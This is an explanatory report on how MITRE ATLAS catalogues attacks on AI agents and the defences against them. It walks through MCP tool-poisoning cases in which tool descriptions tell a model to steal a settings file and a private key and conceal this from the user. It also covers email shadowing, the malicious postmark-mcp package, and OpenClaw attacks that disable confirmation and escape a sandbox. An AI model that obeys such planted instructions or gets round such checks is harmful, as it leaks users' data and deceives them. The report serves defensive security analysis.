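Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes a malicious tool that adds two numbers. In the tool's description, the researchers included instructions for the model to read the user's MCP settings file and a private login key, and to copy both into an extra input field. They also instructed the model to hide this from the user and talk about arithmetic instead.

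When a user asked Cursor to add two numbers, Cursor read the files and sent their contents to the researchers' server as part of the tool call. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window showed a simplified summary that left out the stolen key. The user had even less information than in the Backslash exercise, where the encoded command was visible.

The model has to read the files before it calls the poisoned tool, because the call includes their contents, but MITRE lists these two steps in the reverse order.

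In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that sends email and a malicious one that offered the adding tool. The tool's description contained an instruction to send all email to a different address. Cursor sent the user's messages to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient, and the malicious tool did not need to run. Invariant Labs calls this attack shadowing. It works because the descriptions of all connected tools go into the same context, where text about one tool can change how the model uses another.

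The researchers also warned of a "rug pull", in which a server's owner changes a tool after users have approved it. Less than six months later, someone did this with a fake Postmark server.

### The Postmark incident

Postmark's developers had put the code for their MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Somebody else took the name postmark-mcp on npm and uploaded the genuine code. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package.

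According to Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, the first 15 versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put the attacker's address in the BCC field of every outgoing email. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) shows that the package was in a public database of malicious software by 26 September. The developer deleted it from npm after Koi contacted them, but copies already installed continued to forward users' mail.

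MITRE's steps for this case include impersonation and a rug pull. The agents had no sign that the email tool was adding a recipient.

The number of victims is uncertain. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week and MITRE more than 1,000, while ThaiCERT gives a total of just over 1,643 before the package was removed. If ThaiCERT's total is right, downloads can have continued at Koi's rate for only about a week. Koi also estimates that the attacker received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in use, and that these 300 belonged to separate organisations that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi presents this as a guess, and downloads are a poor measure of the number of organisations because one developer or automated system can download a package many times.

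### AI Agent Tool Poisoning and its three forms

MITRE created AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) on 30 March 2026, a day before it added the Invariant Labs and Postmark cases. The *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* page in D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, has an earlier wording, in which attackers compromise "benign tools already integrated into the agent's environment". That wording did not fit Invariant Labs' addition tool, which was malicious from the start.

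On 31 July 2026 MITRE rewrote the definition to include tools that are malicious when first published and divided the technique by which part of the tool the attacker poisons.

| Form | ID | What the attacker poisons | Example | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition and Instructions | AML.T0110.000 | The text that tells the model what the tool does | Invariant Labs' adding tool | Demonstrated |
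| Implementation | AML.T0110.001 | The code that runs when the agent calls the tool | The Postmark package | Realized |
| Runtime Response | AML.T0110.002 | The results that the tool returns | A made-up error message telling the agent to open a file | Feasible |

A poisoned tool definition works only if the model follows it, so a model that is better at ignoring stray instructions is safer. Such a model would not have helped against the Postmark package, whose code copied the emails whatever the model did. A poisoned tool response also works only if the model follows an instruction in it or accepts false information. Reading the tool's description before installing it would not reveal this attack, because the malicious text appears only when the tool is in use.

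The Demonstrated label for poisoned definitions may be out of date. Microsoft (2026) wrote in June that techniques of the kind Invariant Labs disclosed had appeared that year against "a growing range of enterprise agents". Its detailed example is an invoice-handling agent connected to an outside company's MCP server, but Microsoft presents this as a pattern rather than a named victim's case.

Runtime Response and AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) both send the model malicious text through a tool, but they differ in where the text comes from. For example, an agent might search a company's shared documents and get back a page with a planted instruction. This is data poisoning if an attacker edited the page and the search tool returned it unchanged, and tool poisoning if the tool inserted the instruction into a clean page. Removing the tool solves the problem only for tool poisoning,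 because any other tool that reads an edited page would return the same instruction.

The Atlassian and Cursor cases both involved legitimate tools, so neither counts as tool poisoning. MITRE labels them as Prompt Infiltration and Drive-by Compromise, not as data poisoning. A search of ATLAS for only tool poisoning would therefore miss two of the four MCP cases described here.

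## Defences in ATLAS and the response of practitioners

MITRE added eight mitigations for AI agents in autumn 2025, six dated 29 October and two dated 25 November. The table lists the techniques that MITRE links to each in the July 2026 data file.

| Mitigation | ID | Linked techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged AI Agent Permissions Configuration | AML.M0026 | AI Agent Tool Invocation, RAG Credential Harvesting, Data from AI Services (both sub-techniques), Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
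| Single-User AI Agent Permissions Configuration | AML.M0027 | The same as AML.M0026 |
| AI Agent Tools Permissions Configuration | AML.M0028 | The same as AML.M0026, without RAG Credential Harvesting and RAG Databases |
| Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions | AML.M0029 | AI Agent Tool Invocation, Exfiltration and Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data | AML.M0030 | The same as AML.M0029 |
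| Memory Hardening | AML.M0031 | AI Agent Context Poisoning, Memory |
| Segmentation of AI Agent Components | AML.M0032 | Active Scanning, AI Agent Tool Invocation, Data from AI Services (both sub-techniques), Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting |
| Input and Output Validation for AI Agent Components | AML.M0033 | LLM Prompt Injection (all forms), AI Agent Tool Invocation, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

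All of them except Memory Hardening aim to limit what an attacker can do through an agent's tools. This emphasis makes sense if developers cannot reliably prevent prompt injection. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a study of how attackers word injected prompts, says the field now broadly agrees that prompt injection can be contained but not solved. It adds that OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have said so publicly.

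### Permissions

Three of the mitigations concern permissions. An agent that serves several people or has more access than an ordinary user should get only the access its task requires (least privilege). An agent that acts for one user should not have permissions that the user could not have. A tool that several agents share should take on the permissions of whichever agent calls it. Developers can often set this up in the MCP server.

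Such limits would have helped in Zenity's exercise, where a customer service agent emailed Salesforce records to a stranger. If the agent could have looked up only the records of the person writing in, the stranger would have learned little. But matching an agent's permissions to its user's would not have stopped the Atlassian attack, because the support engineer could read every customer's tickets. The company would have had to give Claude less access than the engineer had, perhaps to only one ticket at a time. Claude could then no longer compare a new problem with similar ones from other customers, and that comparison may be why a support team wanted an agent.

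### Human approval

Under Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions, a person approves an agent's actions before the agent takes them. MITRE acknowledges that the security benefits "may be at odds with operational overhead costs of additional approvals". It suggests minimal oversight for minor, repetitive tasks. When an action could have serious consequences, several people, possibly from different organisations, may need to approve it.

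Too many requests can also make approval less safe. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which reviewers click through requests without reading them. A workflow with five agents can turn one operation into five requests. Some systems go ahead automatically if nobody answers in time, so an attacker could submit a dangerous request on a Friday and have it run before anyone looks on Monday. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to help draw up these threats, which are not reports of actual attacks.

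The ATLAS case studies provide firmer evidence that approval can fail. Cursor's approval window did not show the private key that Invariant Labs' addition tool was stealing. Someone using the fake Postmark server could have checked the text and recipient of every email and found nothing wrong, because the server added the attacker's address afterwards. An attacker may also be able to switch approval off, as a researcher did with OpenClaw in February 2026.

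### Untrusted data and memory

Under MITRE's mitigation Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data, the software blocks automatic tool calls or asks the user to confirm them only after untrusted text enters the model's context. Embrace the Red's delayed instruction got around a similar rule in Gemini that lasted only one turn. A strict version of MITRE's rule would still have applied on the next turn, because the malicious email was still in the context. But it would also make an email assistant tiresome to use, because nearly everything the assistant does involves reading outside text and it would keep asking for permission.

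The software also has to keep track of which text is untrusted, and saved memories can make this difficult. MITRE (2026) found that the OpenClaw assistant stored text from web pages, users' commands and the output of third-party add-ons in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates. An instruction from a hostile page could therefore later appear to have come from the user.

The current version of Memory Hardening, which MITRE revised in July 2026, calls for a record of where each memory came from, limits on who can change it and a history of good versions to restore. The victim of the false-memory attack on ChatGPT could have used such records to find the false facts and trace them to the shared document.

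### Segmentation and validation

Segmentation puts boundaries around an agent's tools and data sources. Developers can run code in a sandbox with limited network access, rebuild the sandbox from a clean copy before each run, and cap how often the agent calls a tool. A cap would have slowed a thief using Zenity's method, which yielded only dozens of records per email. Microsoft's attack on the Claude Code GitHub Action showed that the boundaries have to cover every tool.

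Validation means checking the inputs and outputs of tools and data sources, for example by rejecting data in the wrong format or looking for secrets. MITRE says the checks should run outside the agent, presumably because a model that has followed an injected prompt can't be relied on to check its own output. A check for secrets might have caught the private key in the input to Invariant Labs' tool. It would have been less likely to catch ZombieAgent, which leaked text one character at a time. EchoLeak got past an output filter.

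### Evidence that the defences work

MITRE uses maturity labels to grade the evidence for attacks, but ATLAS has no equivalent for defences. For each link between a mitigation and a technique, ATLAS briefly explains how the mitigation could help but gives no test results.

Research on similar defences is not very encouraging. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents, including academic papers, security advisories and incident reports. It found 660 cases in which a source matched a safeguard to an attack, but only 278 of these pairs had been tested directly. The reviewers rated protection as strong in 32 of the tested pairs, partial in 107 and limited in 139. For instance, they gave a filter based on the safety model LlamaGuard a "limited" rating against poisoned MCP tool descriptions. The review did not assess ATLAS, and its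 coders sometimes disagreed on how to classify a safeguard. Still, ATLAS's links between mitigations and techniques are the same kind of claim, so a technique with seven linked mitigations is not necessarily well defended.

Seven of the eight defences are linked to Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, but most of them would have done little against the Postmark theft. They mainly limit what a manipulated agent can do, whereas here the user wanted the agent to send the email, and an email tool needs permission to send email. Users could have protected themselves by staying on an earlier version of the package or by checking the code before each update. Truong-Le and colleagues recommend both kinds of measure for tools that can change after review.

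The same review found few ways to clean up after an attack. Of the 452 safeguards it identified, 247 are meant to prevent attacks and 141 to detect them. Another 48, including sandboxes and approval requests, limit the damage. Only 14 repair what the attacker changed, and two support the wider response, such as warning others who may be affected. Memory Hardening is unusual among the ATLAS agent mitigations because it covers repair.

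### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE published its OpenClaw investigation on 9 February 2026, six days after the latest of the four attacks it covers. These include the exposed control panels and HiddenLayer's malicious web page. In another attack, researchers hid a malicious prompt in a "skill", an add-on that OpenClaw users can download from a public registry. They also exploited weaknesses in the registry's API to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

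The remaining attack takes milliseconds and begins when a user clicks a link to a malicious page. The page turns off user confirmation in OpenClaw's configuration, and the attacker then breaks out of the sandbox and runs commands on the user's computer.

Sundar (2026) explains in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that the team mapped the attacks to ATLAS to find "chokepoint techniques", which attackers rely on. The common techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. A defence against one of these could block several attack routes.

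However, MITRE recommended no defence against Modify AI Agent Configuration and listed the mitigations as "Still Under Investigation". In the July file, none of the eight agent mitigations links to this technique, Discover AI Agent Configuration or Credentials from AI Agent Configuration, so an agent's configuration is the clearest gap in this group of defences. The only relevant link for Modify AI Agent Configuration among the later additions is to AI Red Team, which MITRE created in July and in which testers attack the system. MITRE suggests that they try to change the agent's settings without permission and that developers use the results to improve access controls, monitoring and recovery.

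MITRE's February report lists six mitigations for AI Agent Context Poisoning, including guardrails, logging and segmentation, but the July data file links only one of them, Memory Hardening, to that technique. A team that relies on the data file alone would miss the other five.

The report's claim that MITRE discovered seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw" is hard to take literally if, as MITRE also says, all the techniques had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere.

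### Who uses ATLAS for agents

OpenClaw's community-maintained *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* also uses ATLAS to document threats to the assistant, its connections to chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and its registry of skills. This is good evidence of use, since the people who build the agent are applying ATLAS to their own product. The security company Trellix instead mapped attacks on OpenClaw, including prompt injection through emails and documents, to ATT&CK.

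*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) draws on the ATLAS techniques for context poisoning and configuration changes to test how far an operating system can protect an agent's own files. It sorts attacks by the kind of file, what the attacker does to it (modify, add, delete or block access) and the size of the change, which gives 23 combinations and 43 specific attacks. The paper cautions that matching an attack to ATLAS places it among established threats but is not evidence that anyone has observed it.

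The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026), in its *Technology Radar*, recommends ATLAS for threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a system. It has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise. It rates ATLAS "Assess", meaning worth exploring, a more cautious rating than "Trial" or "Adopt".

Large organisations help write ATLAS through MITRE's Secure AI project. Besides security companies, the members include five banks, the hospital operator HCA Healthcare and Siemens, all more likely to buy security products than to sell them. In addition to the new techniques, Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies, but do not say how many concern agents. Members also helped write scripts that test an organisation's chatbot with prompt injection.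 MITRE plans to release the code and connect it to Caldera, its software for running mock attacks. This is evidence that companies contribute to ATLAS, but not that they use it in daily work.

There is less evidence that practitioners use ATLAS for detection. Vectra AI points out that ATLAS data comes in STIX 2.1, a standard format that threat-intelligence and security-monitoring tools can load automatically. This makes adoption easier but isn't evidence of how many teams have adopted it. Zenity, which helped to write ATLAS, calls it "a practical operational resource". Even a tool that labels its alerts with ATLAS techniques may detect those techniques badly. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense reports this problem with ATT&CK, where high coverage of techniques can hide gaps in what the rules detect.

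Teams that want to write detection rules may need more than ATLAS offers. *ADR* (2026), which describes a system for detecting attacks on companies' agents, has its own list of 17 techniques, each with a field for detection guidance that ATLAS technique records lack. The nearest substitute in ATLAS is an older mitigation, AI Telemetry Logging, which MITRE links to tool invocation, data collection, exfiltration and data destruction. It recommends logging an agent's decisions, data access and tool use, but doesn't specify which patterns in those logs would indicate an attack.

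### ATLAS and the OWASP list

ATLAS also has competition from OWASP, a non-profit best known for its top-ten lists of software security risks. OWASP now has a list for agents, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) uses that list to index 451 records of agent failures, including research demonstrations.

ATLAS describes an attack in more detail than OWASP does. Under the registry's rules, the fake Postmark server would be classed as Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, a category that includes hostile MCP servers, and Zenity's attack on the customer service agent as Agent Goal Hijack. OWASP categories are quick to assign and easy to count, but ATLAS splits Zenity's attack into 14 steps, and a defender might try to block any of them.

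Some researchers use both ATLAS and OWASP. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) maps its attack categories to ATLAS and to OWASP's list for LLM applications, and describes the matches as conceptual and not one-to-one. *Self-State Attacks* takes its techniques from ATLAS and ATT&CK and its consequences from OWASP's work on agents.

### Criticisms of the agent entries

There are few independent assessments of the agent entries. Most researchers who cite ATLAS use it as a reference, and criticisms tend to be brief remarks in papers about other subjects.

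*Oracle Poisoning* (2026) argues that ATLAS does not distinguish between corrupting data during training and corrupting data that an agent looks up while working. The paper examines attacks that corrupt a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the connections between them. When two Claude models read the corrupted data through real tools, they trusted it every time. The researchers matched the attack to Poison Training Data "by analogy" and asked MITRE for a dedicated technique.

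ATLAS does make this distinction, with separate entries for RAG Poisoning and AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning. The second seems to fit the attack well, since the models read the corrupted data through tools. Researchers who had studied the subject closely used neither entry, which suggests that the right one can be hard to find.

Damianakis and Psounis complain more broadly that ATLAS, OWASP and the US standards agency NIST each divide up prompt injection differently and have little in common beyond the split between direct and indirect attacks. Their scheme classifies injected text by how it gets the model to obey, such as by imitating a system prompt. On this view, poisoned memories and poisoned MCP tools are new ways to deliver familiar attacks.

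That is a useful way to build test prompts, but defenders also need to know which channel carried the malicious text so they can remove it. ATLAS separates the channels, although this makes some of its entries overlap.

Attacks that spread from one agent to another are a more convincing gap. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* classifies them as indirect prompt injection, because the malicious text arrives in another agent's message. That classification describes how the text reaches an agent, but not what happens when one agent trusts another or passes on its permissions. The ATLAS entry for self-replicating prompts (AML.T0061) also covers part of the problem.

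Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure this gap across 16 security frameworks, including ATLAS. They scored each framework on a three-point scale against 193 threats to systems with several agents. OWASP's work on agents scored highest, at 65.3%. This appears to be a share of the maximum score, because they also report that no framework covers most of the threats in any category. The result is weak evidence about the autumn additions, because they describe a version of ATLAS from spring 2025. The threat list also makes gaps more likely to appear, because the researchers told the AI model that helped write it to look for risks that earlier work on single agents had not covered.
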